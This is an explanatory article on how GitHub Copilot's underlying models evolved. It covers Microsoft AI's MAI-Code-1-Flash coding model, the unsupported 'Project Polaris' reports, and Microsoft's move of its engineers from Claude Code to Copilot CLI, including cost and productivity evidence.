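# Microsoft's in-house coding model for GitHub Copilot

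## GitHub Copilot and its models before May 2026

GitHub Copilot is an AI coding assistant that Microsoft sells through its subsidiary GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code. Programmers use it in their code editor, on GitHub's website and in the terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. It completes code as they type, answers questions about a project and carries out whole programming tasks. Large language models produce the code, and for almost five years those models came from other companies, first OpenAI and later also Anthropic and Google. On 2 June 2026 Microsoft released MAI-Code-1-Flash, a coding model that its AI division, Microsoft AI, had trained for Copilot. The company improved the model in August and followed it with MAI Code 2 in November.

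### From completing lines to finishing tasks

Copilot began as autocomplete for code. GitHub (2021) opened it to a limited number of testers on 29 June 2021. As the programmer typed, Copilot suggested the next line or an entire function based on the code already in the file. It worked best in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go. Copilot Chat followed in 2023 and let programmers ask questions and make requests in ordinary English. With Copilot Edits, introduced in October 2024, the user picked a set of files and described a change, and Copilot proposed edits across all of them. The programmer still had to run the result and, if it failed, paste the error message back into the chat.

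In February 2025, GitHub added agent mode to Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. In agent mode, Copilot edits files, proposes terminal commands and runs them if the user agrees. It uses any error messages to correct its code, and continues until it has finished every part of the request. It can also add steps that the request needs but the user didn't mention.

In May 2025 GitHub (2025) released a preview of the next version, Copilot coding agent, which runs on a computer in the cloud and can work without the programmer present. The user assigns it an issue, GitHub's term for a written bug report or request, and gets back a pull request, a set of proposed changes for a person to review before they enter the project. GitHub recommended the agent for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases". GitHub lets it change only its own copies of the code and reach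 only a short list of internet addresses, and does not let the person who requested the work approve it.

Copilot CLI, which runs in the terminal, entered public preview in September 2025. In *GitHub Copilot CLI is now in public preview*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) wrote that it had "the same basic shape" as several existing tools, including Claude Code, the Anthropic coding agent that Microsoft later withdrew from its own engineers. By the time GitHub opened Copilot CLI to all subscribers on 25 February 2026, it had a mode that drafts a plan for the user to approve before writing code, and an "autopilot" mode that completes a task without stopping for permission (GitHub, 2026). It could also split a job among several specialised agents at once, or hand it to the cloud agent and free the terminal for other work.

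### One bug fix, from request to tested change

Suppose an online shop has a page that exports the day's orders to a spreadsheet, but the export always leaves out the last order. A programmer describes the bug in an issue and assigns it to Copilot.

The harness acts first. It is the software that gives the model tools, files and instructions and runs its commands. In Copilot's cloud agent, it starts a temporary computer, copies the project onto it and searches for code relevant to the issue. It then sends the model one long text that starts with standing instructions, followed by the issue, the relevant code and a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files, and running commands.

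The model can only produce text, which it reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It cannot open the file that handles exports, so it produces a request to open it, in a format that the harness recognises. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the text and sends everything back to the model. The text now includes the faulty line, a loop that stops one order too early. The model produces a corrected line, which the harness writes into the file. The model then produces a command to run the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should.

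One test fails because the code for the spreadsheet's summary line, which counts the orders, contains the same mistake, so the count no longer matches the rows above it. The harness adds the error message to the text, the model produces a second correction and a new test for the last order, and this time every test passes. The harness saves the changes in a draft pull request and notifies the programmer. A model that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps in this way is a coding agent.

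Such a loop uses many tokens. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole text each time, along with whatever the last step added. If the first call holds 5,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, the tenth call holds 23,000, and the ten calls together total 140,000. Model providers generally charge by the token, though often less for text repeated from an earlier call. A lower price per token or fewer steps to the answer therefore matters far more for an agent than for a single question in a chat.

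The same bug fix shows how one model can get different scores in two harnesses. Benchmarks for coding agents usually report a pass rate, the percentage of tasks a model completes correctly. If a second harness cut long test results to their first fifty lines, and the message about the summary line were on line eighty, the model would never receive the message, the summary line would stay wrong, and the task would count as a failure. Some harnesses also allow more steps than others, and some require edits in a format the model never practised, which leads to more mistakes. Harnesses also differ in how they handle text that exceeds the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Copilot CLI compresses the earlier part of a session when it reaches about 95% of that limit, and the agent loses any detail dropped then unless it looks it up again. A pass rate therefore measures a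 model and a harness together, and a comparison of two models means little unless the reader knows which harness each one ran in.

This is also an opportunity for Microsoft, which owns Copilot's harness and can train a model inside it. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* gives access to both the harness and the model as one reason a small, efficient model can take over work from larger ones.

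### Whose models Copilot ran

For its first three years, Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models. The first was OpenAI Codex, an early version of the language model GPT-3 with extra training on code. Copilot Chat started on GPT-3.5 and later moved to GPT-4. GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* says that by 2024 the company was using a range of OpenAI models up to GPT-4o, including smaller ones where speed mattered more. In October 2024, GitHub announced that users would be able to choose their model. The new choices were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and two new OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Organisations could decide which models their staff could use. By April 2026, GitHub also listed Grok Code Fast 1, from Elon Musk's company xAI.

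In early 2026, Copilot had several default models for people who didn't choose one, depending on the part of the product. The defaults in chat and in the editor were OpenAI's. GitHub (2025) had made GPT-4.1 the default for Chat, Edits and agent mode in May 2025. Code completion switched in August to a version of GPT-4.1 that, according to GitHub's *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025), had been trained further on code and on users' feedback. GPT-4.1 was also the base model for business customers, which is the model an organisation gets until it has approved others.

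In March 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex would take over that role and promised to keep it available until 4 February 2027, so that large companies could finish their security reviews without the model changing. GitHub cited a "significantly high code survival rate", roughly how much of the model's code programmers keep, but gave no figure. GitHub's *GPT-5.3-Codex is now the base model for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) confirmed that the switch took effect on 17 May. The first news report of Microsoft's own coding model came eleven days later.

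Copilot's agents used Anthropic models by default. The cloud agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 until September 2025, when GitHub moved individual subscribers to Claude Sonnet 4.5 automatically and let business customers use it if an administrator allowed it, according to GitHub's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 is in public preview for Copilot coding agent* (2025). By February 2026, business users could choose among four Anthropic and three OpenAI models. If their administrator had enabled none of these, they got Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent model picker for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026). Copilot CLI also started on Claude Sonnet 4. GitHub later made Claude Sonnet 4.5 its default, and a release of 20 February 2026, recorded in NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 0.0.413* (2026), moved users of that model to a newer default.

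OpenAI's models were the defaults for code completion and chat, and Anthropic's were the defaults for the two agents that do the longest jobs. A long job can use many times as many tokens as a chat question, so Microsoft stood to save the most per request by using a cheaper model of its own in the agents.

Users could also let Copilot choose the model through a setting called Auto, which became generally available in Visual Studio Code in December 2025. At that stage, Auto chose based on which models had spare capacity, regardless of how hard the task was. Paying subscribers who used it got a 10% discount, so a request that would have used one unit of their allowance used 0.9 (GitHub, 2025). GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection* lists seven models that Auto could choose from for Chat in early 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and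 Claude Haiku 4.5, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, and a model called Raptor mini. GitHub could change the list at any time, so Microsoft could send work to a new model without waiting for users to select it.

Of the models on that list, Raptor mini came closest to being Microsoft's own. Microsoft made it by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-5 mini (training the finished model further for a narrower purpose), so GitHub lists it under OpenAI models. Copilot's wider menu included a second model of this kind, Goldeneye, which was fine-tuned from GPT-5.1-Codex. Microsoft therefore had some practice adapting OpenAI's models to Copilot before 2026.

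### Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI, the division that would train a replacement, was set up to work on consumer products and research. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2024), told employees on 19 March 2024 that Suleyman was joining the company as chief executive of the new division. Suleyman had co-founded Inflection and DeepMind, which Google later bought. Karén Simonyan, another of Inflection's founders, became chief scientist. The division's task was "advancing Copilot and our other consumer AI products and research". "Copilot" here refers to Microsoft's general-purpose assistant for consumers, which is a separate product from GitHub Copilot.

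Seventeen months later, on 28 August 2025, Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025) presented the division's first in-house models. MAI-Voice-1 generates speech, and MAI-1-preview works with text. Engadget's *Microsoft introduces a pair of in-house AI models* noted that MAI-1-preview was the first foundation model (a large, general model on which a company can build many products) that Microsoft had trained from start to finish. Microsoft put it on LMArena, a public site where people compare models' answers, and planned to test it in parts of the consumer assistant. Suleyman said the team had focused on efficiency and cost in both models, and Microsoft had the same aim for its 2026 coding models.

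Copilot's code completion still relied on OpenAI when Engadget called Microsoft AI's two new models a declaration of independence from the company. GitHub had moved the feature to its tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the day before. MAI-1-preview was not a candidate for code completion. According to Weights & Biases' *Two New Models from Microsoft AI*, Microsoft AI had trained it to follow instructions and answer everyday questions.

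Microsoft AI's next models, announced in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, were MAI-Transcribe-1, which turns speech into text, and MAI-Image-2, which generates images. Microsoft AI offered them to developers alongside MAI-Voice-1. It had built none of these earlier models for coding.

The division had meanwhile expanded its ambitions beyond consumer products. It now had a superintelligence team, named after the usual word for AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. At Build, Microsoft's yearly developer conference, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) described the goal as "Humanist Superintelligence", very capable AI "explicitly designed to serve people". On the same day, 2 June, Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) announced seven new in-house models, which Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) credited to the superintelligence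 team.

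## The report of 28 May 2026 and what Build confirmed

On 28 May 2026, five days before Build opened, Aaron Holmes reported in The Information, a subscription technology news site, that Microsoft would unveil a set of its own AI models at the conference. One was a coding model meant to make GitHub Copilot more competitive. Holmes's only source was an unnamed person "with direct knowledge of the plans", who said the other models would come in various sizes and specialise in transcription, reasoning, speech and images. The set would build on in-house models that Microsoft had previewed earlier in the year.

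The headline called the release a "comeback attempt". Copilot led the market early on, but Holmes wrote that it had since lost ground to Claude Code and to Cursor, a code editor built around AI. He left open whether Microsoft could win over the developers who would be in the audience.

Reuters carried the story the same day, and its reporter, Deborah Sophia, added that Microsoft declined to comment. She wrote that the coding model was meant to "boost the usage" of Copilot, whereas Holmes had written of Copilot's competitiveness. Microsoft could achieve one without the other, since a cheaper model might lead existing subscribers to use Copilot more without persuading anyone to give up Claude Code.

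*Microsoft to Reveal Homegrown Coding Model at Build 2026* (2026), the news aggregator Particle's summary of the day's coverage, listed the model's name, size, architecture, benchmark results and exact release date as undisclosed. Sophia's account did not give a price either. Without a size or a price, readers could not tell whether Microsoft had built a large model to compete with the best ones in Claude Code or a small, cheap one for routine work.

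### Why Microsoft's shares rose that day

Sophia wrote that Microsoft's shares "climbed on the report" and were last up nearly 3%. According to The Motley Fool's *Why Microsoft Stock Is Surging Today* (2026), they were up 3.4% at 3:05 pm in New York, after rising as much as 4.1%. Gotrade's *Wall Street Hits Record High on Snowflake 36% Surge* put the day's gain at 3.5%.

Most of that gain probably came from the strong quarterly results of Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data. Investors had been selling software shares for months because they feared that AI would make subscription software obsolete, and Snowflake's results eased that fear. Kiplinger's *Snowflake Keeps the Tech Stock Rally Alive* reports that Snowflake's shares rose 36.5%, their best day ever. Trading Economics' *US Stocks Set New Records* (2026) records rises of 6.5% for ServiceNow, more than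 6% for Oracle and more than 8% for Palantir.

Market commentators treated the report as a minor reason for the rise in Microsoft's share price. Barchart's *Microsoft (MSFT) Stock Trades Up, Here Is Why* listed Snowflake first among the reasons. The Motley Fool listed the expected models third, after a favourable Morgan Stanley forecast for Microsoft's cloud business and a new partnership between Dell and the US Department of Defense.

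Comparing Microsoft with other software companies gives a rough estimate of the report's effect. A large exchange-traded fund of software shares rose 2.8% that day, according to Gotrade. If Microsoft would otherwise have matched the fund, only 0.7 percentage points of its 3.5% rise need a separate explanation, and the report, the Morgan Stanley forecast and the Dell deal are all possible causes. Microsoft beat the Nasdaq composite by more, since that index rose 0.9% according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 5/28/2026* (2026), but the index is a weaker comparison because it includes many companies for which Snowflake's results meant little.

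The subtraction is crude. Shares in a company as large and varied as Microsoft often swing less than those of smaller software firms, so more than 0.7 points may have been due to Microsoft's own news. Prices from the minutes after Holmes's story appeared would be better evidence. Even so, someone who read only the Reuters account would have attributed far too much of the share-price move to the coding model.

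On Friday the shares rose another 5.4%. MarketBeat's *Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Stock Price Up 5.4%* again cited the expected coding model, along with reports that Microsoft and Nvidia might preview a "new era of PC". Investors clearly knew about the model by then, but nobody can separate its effect on the share price from that of the Nvidia news.

### The seven models of 2 June

Before the conference, TestingCatalog's *Microsoft readies new MAI voice and image models for Build 2026* (2026) had named three of the other models, MAI-Image-2.5, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 and MAI-Voice-2. Microsoft had also put MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena, the public comparison site formerly called LMArena, where it ranked third for making images from text.

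On 2 June Suleyman presented seven models, covering all five kinds that Holmes had listed. The transcript of his keynote, published by Microsoft AI, describes them as follows:

- MAI-Code-1-Flash, for coding: a small model tuned for Visual Studio Code and Copilot CLI.
- MAI-Thinking-1, for reasoning: a medium-sized model that Suleyman called the division's first reasoning model.
- MAI-Transcribe-1.5, for transcription: turns speech into text in 43 languages.
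- MAI-Voice-2, for speech: reads text aloud in 15 languages, with control over the emotion in the voice.
- MAI-Voice-2-Flash, for speech: a faster, cheaper version for assistants that talk with people in real time.
- MAI-Image-2.5, for images: creates and edits pictures at the highest quality the division then offered.
- MAI-Image-2.5-Flash, for images: a more efficient version for producing pictures in large numbers.

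Windows Central's *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs* (2026) pointed out that some of the models are variants of the same base, so the count of seven is a little generous. Without the two cheaper versions of the voice and image models, there were five, one for each kind of model in the 28 May report.

Holmes's source was right about the event, the week, the five kinds of model and the range of sizes. The statement that the family would build on earlier models was true of the transcription, speech and image models, which all had predecessors with lower version numbers. The reasoning model had no predecessor, and Microsoft AI wrote in *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) that it had trained the coding model "from the ground up".

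The release promised in the headline was only partial. MAI-Image-2.5 was already running in PowerPoint. MAI-Thinking-1, which Suleyman presented as the strongest of the family at reasoning and software engineering, was available only as a private preview on Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies building with AI models. Microsoft AI introduced MAI-Voice-2-Flash to developers later, in *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*. The coding model reached Copilot on the day of the announcement, but at first only for about a tenth of individual users.

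The phrase "comeback attempt" fits the coding model least well. GitHub (2026) introduced the model as "small-tier" and suited to "lightweight coding workflows", and Suleyman compared its size with that of Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main models. Developers who had left Copilot for Claude Code could use much larger Anthropic models there. A small model could make routine work in Copilot cheaper, but those developers had little reason to return for their hardest tasks. GitHub did call it the first in "a new wave" of coding models from Microsoft, so a larger one could follow.

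### The Copilot "super app"

On 29 May, Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft is building a super app*, a Fortune exclusive, that Microsoft was planning a single app for its most popular AI tools. It would connect GitHub Copilot, Copilot's chat function, Copilot Cowork and a new agent feature known internally as Autopilot. Herrera cited two unnamed people familiar with the project, who said that customers disliked switching between Microsoft's various Copilots and that users might be able to move between their personal and work accounts inside the new app.

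Herrera expected Microsoft to mention parts of the project at Build without showing the app, and to launch the app by the end of summer. His sources warned that the plan could change. Microsoft declined to comment on this report too.

The GitHub Copilot app that GitHub (2026) presented at Build was a different product, a desktop app for programmers who direct several coding agents at once. The combined app came on 25 September, a few days into autumn. Herrera's sources had been almost right about the date and right about the main features. Holloway's (2026) *Microsoft revamps Copilot with coding tool, agentic AI features* reported that Microsoft folded its consumer and business apps into one and added a coding tool and an agent called Autopilot. The coding tool, named Code, lets people build an app or a dashboard by describing it in plain language, according to Insider Monkey's *Microsoft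 (MSFT) Puts GitHub's Coding Engine Inside the App*.

### "Project Polaris"

Many websites gave a different account of Microsoft's Copilot announcements at Build. They reported that the company had unveiled a coding model called Project Polaris, which would replace OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as Copilot's default in August.

Kim (2026), in *Project Polaris*, described a model made up of specialised parts for different programming languages, with particular gains in Rust, Haskell and Go. It would run on Maia, Microsoft's own AI chip, and subscribers would have three months to switch back. Vaughan (2026), in *Project Polaris Lands in August*, was still repeating the story on 1 August. He told programmers that the automatic move was starting that month and that GPT-4 Turbo would stop being the default in November.

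The name "Project Polaris" was in circulation before Build. Its earliest known use is in a Codeinate newsletter, *Microsoft Just Declared War on OpenAI (Inside Its Own House)*, which gave it as the codename of the coding model Microsoft was building for Copilot. The name does not appear in Sophia's summary of The Information's report, and Particle had listed the model's name among the things Microsoft had not disclosed. It is unclear where Codeinate got the name.

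Later articles rely on one another. Vaughan's references for Polaris are a Tech Times story of 2 June, a Windows discussion forum and two smaller sites. Machine Herald's *Microsoft Build 2026 Bets on Windows as an Agent Platform* (2026), whose byline names the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, credited its claims about Polaris to two other sites, Windows News and ChatForest. Kim attributed the benchmark results to Microsoft's presentation at Build, but acknowledged that the company had published no scores. A reader could therefore find the same claim on half a dozen sites without finding a statement from Microsoft. Tech Jack Solutions' *Microsoft's Project Polaris* (2026) was more careful than most, marking the name, capabilities and timetable as unconfirmed and noting "source URLs unresolved".

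Microsoft's own accounts of Build do not support the story. Suleyman went through the seven models one by one in his keynote, and Polaris was not among them. The name does not appear in his launch post either. Microsoft (2026) published a long recap for developers, which has a section on MAI-Code-1-Flash and also covers products unrelated to Copilot, such as a quantum chip. The recap includes Project Solara, a platform for devices built around AI agents, but not Project Polaris. It would be strange to leave out a new default model for the company's best-known developer product.

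Kim, Vaughan and Machine Herald never mention MAI-Code-1-Flash, the coding model that Microsoft released that day. Kim warned readers not to confuse Polaris with MAI-Thinking-1. Tech Times, Vaughan's main source, later gave a different account. On 9 June, a week after its story about Polaris, its article *Microsoft's First In-House Coding Model Beats Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) called MAI-Code-1-Flash the company's first in-house coding model.

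The story was also wrong about the model that Polaris was supposed to replace, because GPT-4 Turbo was not Copilot's default in June 2026. GitHub had moved both code completion and chat to GPT-4.1 during 2025. Before that, completion had run on a model based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and then on one based on GPT-4o, according to GitHub's *GPT-4o Copilot* (2025). GitHub's *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat* (2025) records that GPT-4o, a newer model than GPT-4 Turbo, was withdrawn from chat in August 2025. GitHub then retired GPT-4.1 on 1 June 2026, the day before the Build keynote, according to its *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026).

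Copilot did not switch to Polaris in August. On 31 July GitHub (2026) listed the models it would retire from Copilot on 1 September. The list included five models from Google and Anthropic, as well as Raptor mini, which GitHub suggested replacing with MAI-Code-1-Flash. GPT-4 Turbo was not on the list. Microsoft's new coding model that month was MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, released on 11 August. GitHub (2026) left it switched off for business customers until an administrator enabled it, so not every subscriber was moved to it automatically. The same day, GitHub named it as the successor to MAI-Code-1-Flash in *Upcoming deprecation of MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026).

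GitHub did change one default in August. Under the policy in its *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), business customers would automatically get access to many new models unless an administrator opted out before 26 August. The change determined which models employees could choose from but did not make any one of them the default. GitHub announced it on 30 July, almost two months after the Polaris articles began to appear, so the articles cannot have been based on it.

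Microsoft may have used the name Polaris internally, perhaps for the model it released as MAI-Code-1-Flash. That would explain the name, but the articles would still be wrong about other details, including the model to be replaced and the August switch. They were partly right, since Microsoft had built a coding model for Copilot and Suleyman said at Build that his team was optimising MAI-Thinking-1 for the Maia 200 chip. In November, when the supposed three-month grace period would have ended, GitHub (2026) presented MAI Code 2 and MAI Code 2 Flash as the next generation of the MAI coding models.

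## Microsoft's move from Claude Code to Copilot CLI

While Microsoft AI was preparing its coding model for Copilot, thousands of Microsoft employees were using Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic that Microsoft had opened to them in December 2025. On 14 May 2026, two weeks before The Information's report, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that Microsoft was cancelling most of its Claude Code licences and moving its engineers to Copilot CLI.

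### The trial

Microsoft introduced Claude Code to its engineers in stages, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). All three researchers work at Microsoft and had access to its usage records. Certain divisions and individuals got the tool first through a managed programme that began in late 2025, and Microsoft revised the list of users as it went. Use of both Claude Code and Copilot CLI began rising rapidly around 5 January 2026.

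Warren described the wider push in his January newsletter, which also appears on Digitpatrox as *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*. CoreAI, the engineering group under executive vice president Jay Parikh, had been testing Claude Code for some months. A week before the newsletter, Microsoft started asking staff in its Experiences + Devices division to install it. That division makes Windows, Microsoft 365, Outlook, Teams and Surface computers. Microsoft also encouraged designers and project managers who had never written code to build prototypes with it.

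Microsoft expected its software engineers to use both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot and report how they compared. Its communications chief, Frank Shaw, told Warren that companies "regularly test and trial competing products". Warren thought at the time that Microsoft might even sell Claude Code to its cloud customers if the trial went well.

Copilot CLI started at a disadvantage to Claude Code because it was still a preview when the trial began. Microsoft had told Warren in 2025 that 91% of its engineering teams used GitHub Copilot, but most of that use must have been in code editors, since Copilot CLI had only just come out.

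The Miami Herald quoted Warren as writing that Claude Code had become "perhaps a little too popular" by May. Engineers were choosing it over the tool Microsoft sells.

### The cancellation and the two reasons for it

Murphy-Hill and colleagues' data ends on 29 April because Microsoft announced internally soon afterwards that most engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month. Warren reported a later deadline, 30 June, for staff in Experiences + Devices. Most news stories covered only that division, but the researchers' wording suggests that the decision also affected other parts of the company.

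Rajesh Jha, the executive vice president of Experiences + Devices, explained the decision in a memo to staff, which Windows Central's *Microsoft cancels Claude Code licenses, shifting developers to GitHub Copilot CLI* quotes at length. Jha wrote that Microsoft had offered both tools so it could learn quickly and compare them in real engineering work, and that Claude Code had been an important part of that. But he added that Copilot CLI was "a product we can help shape directly with GitHub" to suit Microsoft's code, working methods and security requirements.

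Warren's sources also gave a second, financial reason. Microsoft's financial year ends on 30 June, and cancelling the licences would lower its operating costs. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses* described cost as a major driver of the decision and Jha's explanation as the official one. When Fortune asked Microsoft about the cancellation a week later, the company did not comment.

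The 30 June deadline favours the financial explanation. Jha's memo gives no reason for the deadline, but a company planning its next budget has an obvious reason to end a contract on the last day of its financial year. Most of the savings would fall in the new financial year, however, because Microsoft would still pay for the licences until 30 June.

A change in Anthropic's pricing may also have contributed. PYMNTS's *Rising AI Adoption Is Driving Up Enterprise Costs* reported in April that Anthropic had moved large customers from paying up to $200 a month per person for a set amount of discounted use to paying a flat fee plus the cost of the computing they used. Fredrik Filipsson, who advises companies on software licences, estimated that costs could double or triple for heavy users. Such an increase would help explain why Microsoft promoted Claude Code in January and withdrew it in May.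 But a customer of Microsoft's size may well have had its own terms, and it isn't known whether the change applied to Microsoft.

One weakness in the financial reason is that Claude models stayed available in Copilot CLI. An engineer who gives the same job to the same Claude model there will use roughly as many tokens, and somebody still has to pay Anthropic for them. In *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool*, Kanchwala summarised later reporting by The Information on Microsoft's internal spending on Anthropic's technology, which included Claude models used through Copilot as well as Claude Code. Cancelling the licences would therefore save any per-person fee, but it would cut the token bill only if engineers also moved to cheaper models or used the agent less.

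Jha's reason fits this fact much better, because Microsoft could own the harness without giving up the models. Competition between the two products, which Jha didn't mention in the passages reporters quoted, also fits. Warren wrote that Claude Code had "undermined" Copilot CLI. Microsoft sells Copilot CLI to other companies, and it is hard to recommend a tool that its own engineers avoid. GitHub also learned less about its product's flaws while those engineers used Claude Code.

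Jha's point about security is harder to assess. Claude Code normally connects directly to Anthropic, whereas Copilot CLI connects through GitHub's systems, as a post on Microsoft's developer blog explains. That gives Microsoft more control over where its code goes. But customers can also run Claude Code through Microsoft's Foundry service, and on 1 December 2026 Microsoft published a tutorial explaining how. If its engineers could have used Foundry in May, Microsoft could have avoided the direct connection to Anthropic without moving them off Claude Code.

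Microsoft had concerns about sending data to Anthropic, and in June it restricted employees' use of the Anthropic model Claude Fable 5. *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reported that Anthropic required data from the model to be stored for 30 days, or up to two years if flagged. *Microsoft blocks Claude Fable 5 for employees* (Okemwa, 2026) described the restriction as temporary. The restriction came almost a month after Warren's report and concerned the terms of one model, so it is weak evidence about why Microsoft dropped Claude Code.

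Both reasons were probably genuine. The budget best explains the date, and the wish to control the tool best explains why Microsoft dropped Claude Code but kept Claude. Controlling the tool also made later savings easier, since Microsoft can choose Copilot CLI's default model.

### What engineers kept and what they lost

Engineers who moved to Copilot CLI could still use Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and could switch to OpenAI's and Google's models with a single command. But they lost Anthropic's harness, so a Claude model that had fixed a certain kind of bug in Claude Code might fail to fix the same kind in Copilot CLI.

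News reports agreed that Copilot CLI was behind Claude Code. Windows Central attributed engineers' preference for Claude Code to a "feature disparity", and The Decoder wrote of significant feature gaps, but neither named a missing feature. Copilot CLI already had its planning and autopilot modes by late February, so the difference may have been in how well such features worked.

It is easier to see that engineers with only Copilot CLI lost a backup. The post on Microsoft's developer blog recommended installing both tools because they depend on different systems and are unlikely to fail at the same time. If Anthropic's service failed the day before a client demonstration, an engineer with both tools could carry on in Copilot CLI, and if Copilot CLI failed, they could switch to Claude Code.

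Designers and project managers may have lost more from the move than engineers did. In January, Warren had attributed Claude Code's success to its ease of use for both developers and people without technical training. Jha's reasons for preferring Copilot CLI all concerned engineering.

### Evidence on which tool worked better

Murphy-Hill and colleagues provide the only measured comparison of the two tools inside Microsoft, and it favours Copilot CLI. They counted merged pull requests, meaning those that a project has accepted, between 5 January and 29 April 2026. For this comparison they included only engineers who had used one tool and not the other, and compared each engineer's weeks with the tool to the same engineer's weeks without it.

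Engineers merged 11.4% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code, and 24.9% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI. At those rates, an engineer who normally merges four a week would merge about four and a half with Claude Code and about five with Copilot CLI.

The result surprised the authors, because public comparisons at the time generally favoured Claude Code. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft better because the company owns GitHub and could influence how the harness was built. The second explanation is close to Jha's argument for keeping Copilot CLI.

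The comparison can't settle the matter. A count of merged pull requests is higher for engineers who split their work into many small changes, and it doesn't measure the quality of the code. A week also counted as a week of use whether the engineer had opened the tool on one day or on five. Across both tools, the gain rose from 15.0% with three days of use to 50.1% with five or more. If Copilot CLI's users opened it on more days, they would show a bigger gain even if the tools were equally good.

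The comparison also leaves out everyone who used both tools, although Microsoft had asked its engineers to use both and these people were best placed to judge. Some of them may appear in a survey the authors used, of 609 people who had attended an internal event about coding agents. Several respondents had moved towards Copilot CLI after the event, and one had "left [Claude Code] behind". But people who answer a survey about an event where Microsoft demonstrated its tools are not a fair sample.

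The authors acknowledge that working for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI, may have influenced their choices. Their paper appeared in July, after the licences had ended, so the decision cannot have been based on the published version, though Jha may have seen similar figures earlier. The authors worked the way Microsoft was now asking its engineers to work, drafting the paper and writing its analysis code in GitHub Copilot, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus models.

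### The $2,000 figure

Many articles about the cancellation reported that Claude Code had a high cost. VibecodedThis's *Microsoft Is Cutting Claude Code Access for Thousands of Engineers* blamed costs "spiraling to $2,000 per engineer per month". *Microsoft Cancels Claude Code Licenses as AI Bills Hit $2,000 per Engineer*, an article for investors, added that the bills had exhausted Microsoft's budgets.

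These figures almost certainly come from Uber, whose chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information in April that the company had used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem* (Angelo, 2026), a Fortune article of 22 May, covers this directly after the story about Microsoft's licences. The article keeps the two companies separate, but a careless reader or a program summarising several articles could easily merge the two stories.

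Quartz (2026) gives the Uber figures in more detail, citing Forbes for some of them. A typical engineer's bill was between $150 and $250 a month, and only the heaviest users reached $500 to $2,000. The number that websites attributed to Microsoft was therefore the top of Uber's range. Neppalli Naga had the highest rate of spending in the Quartz article, using $1,200 worth of tokens in a two-hour demonstration.

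The claim that between 84% and 95% of engineers used Claude Code each month is also about Uber, and it combines two measurements. According to Quartz, 84% of Uber's engineers used Claude Code in March, up from about a third in February. The 95% figure, which Uber disclosed with its first-quarter results, is the share who used any AI coding tool in a month.

A third number is wrong even for Uber. People Matters, in an article about Microsoft, correctly attributed the high bills to Uber but wrote that Uber had exhausted an AI budget of $3.4 billion. Uber spent that much on all its research and development in 2025. People Matters also reported that about 5,000 engineers had Claude Code. If each had spent $2,000 a month, the total for four months would have been $40 million, a little over 1% of $3.4 billion.

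Better figures, published about three months after the cancellation, show that Microsoft's costs were high too. TNW's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reported in August that many Microsoft engineers had been spending from hundreds to a few thousand dollars a month on tokens, so a bill of $2,000 was quite possible there. But that range covers all AI use at work, not only Claude Code, and the report doesn't give an average cost per person for the Claude Code trial.

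### After 30 June

The deadline coincided with a wider effort to limit staff spending on AI. On 3 June, Semafor quoted Parikh questioning the value of heavy token use: "Just generating a lot of code doesn't do anything." From July, every Microsoft division had a token budget, and employees could track their own use on an internal dashboard.

Parikh explained the new rules in an email that 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* made public in August. "Tokenmaxxing" is slang for using as many tokens as possible, which some companies had encouraged with internal leaderboards. Cloud Wars quoted more of the email, in which Parikh linked the rules to growing use of GitHub Copilot and asked staff to watch their token use. He wanted them to choose a model that suited the task instead of always using the most powerful one.

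Microsoft also changed the default model for its employees to a cheaper one, according to TNW. Cancelling Claude Code licences alone could not have produced this saving. The new default came from OpenAI, although Microsoft AI's first coding model had been in Copilot for about two months by then.

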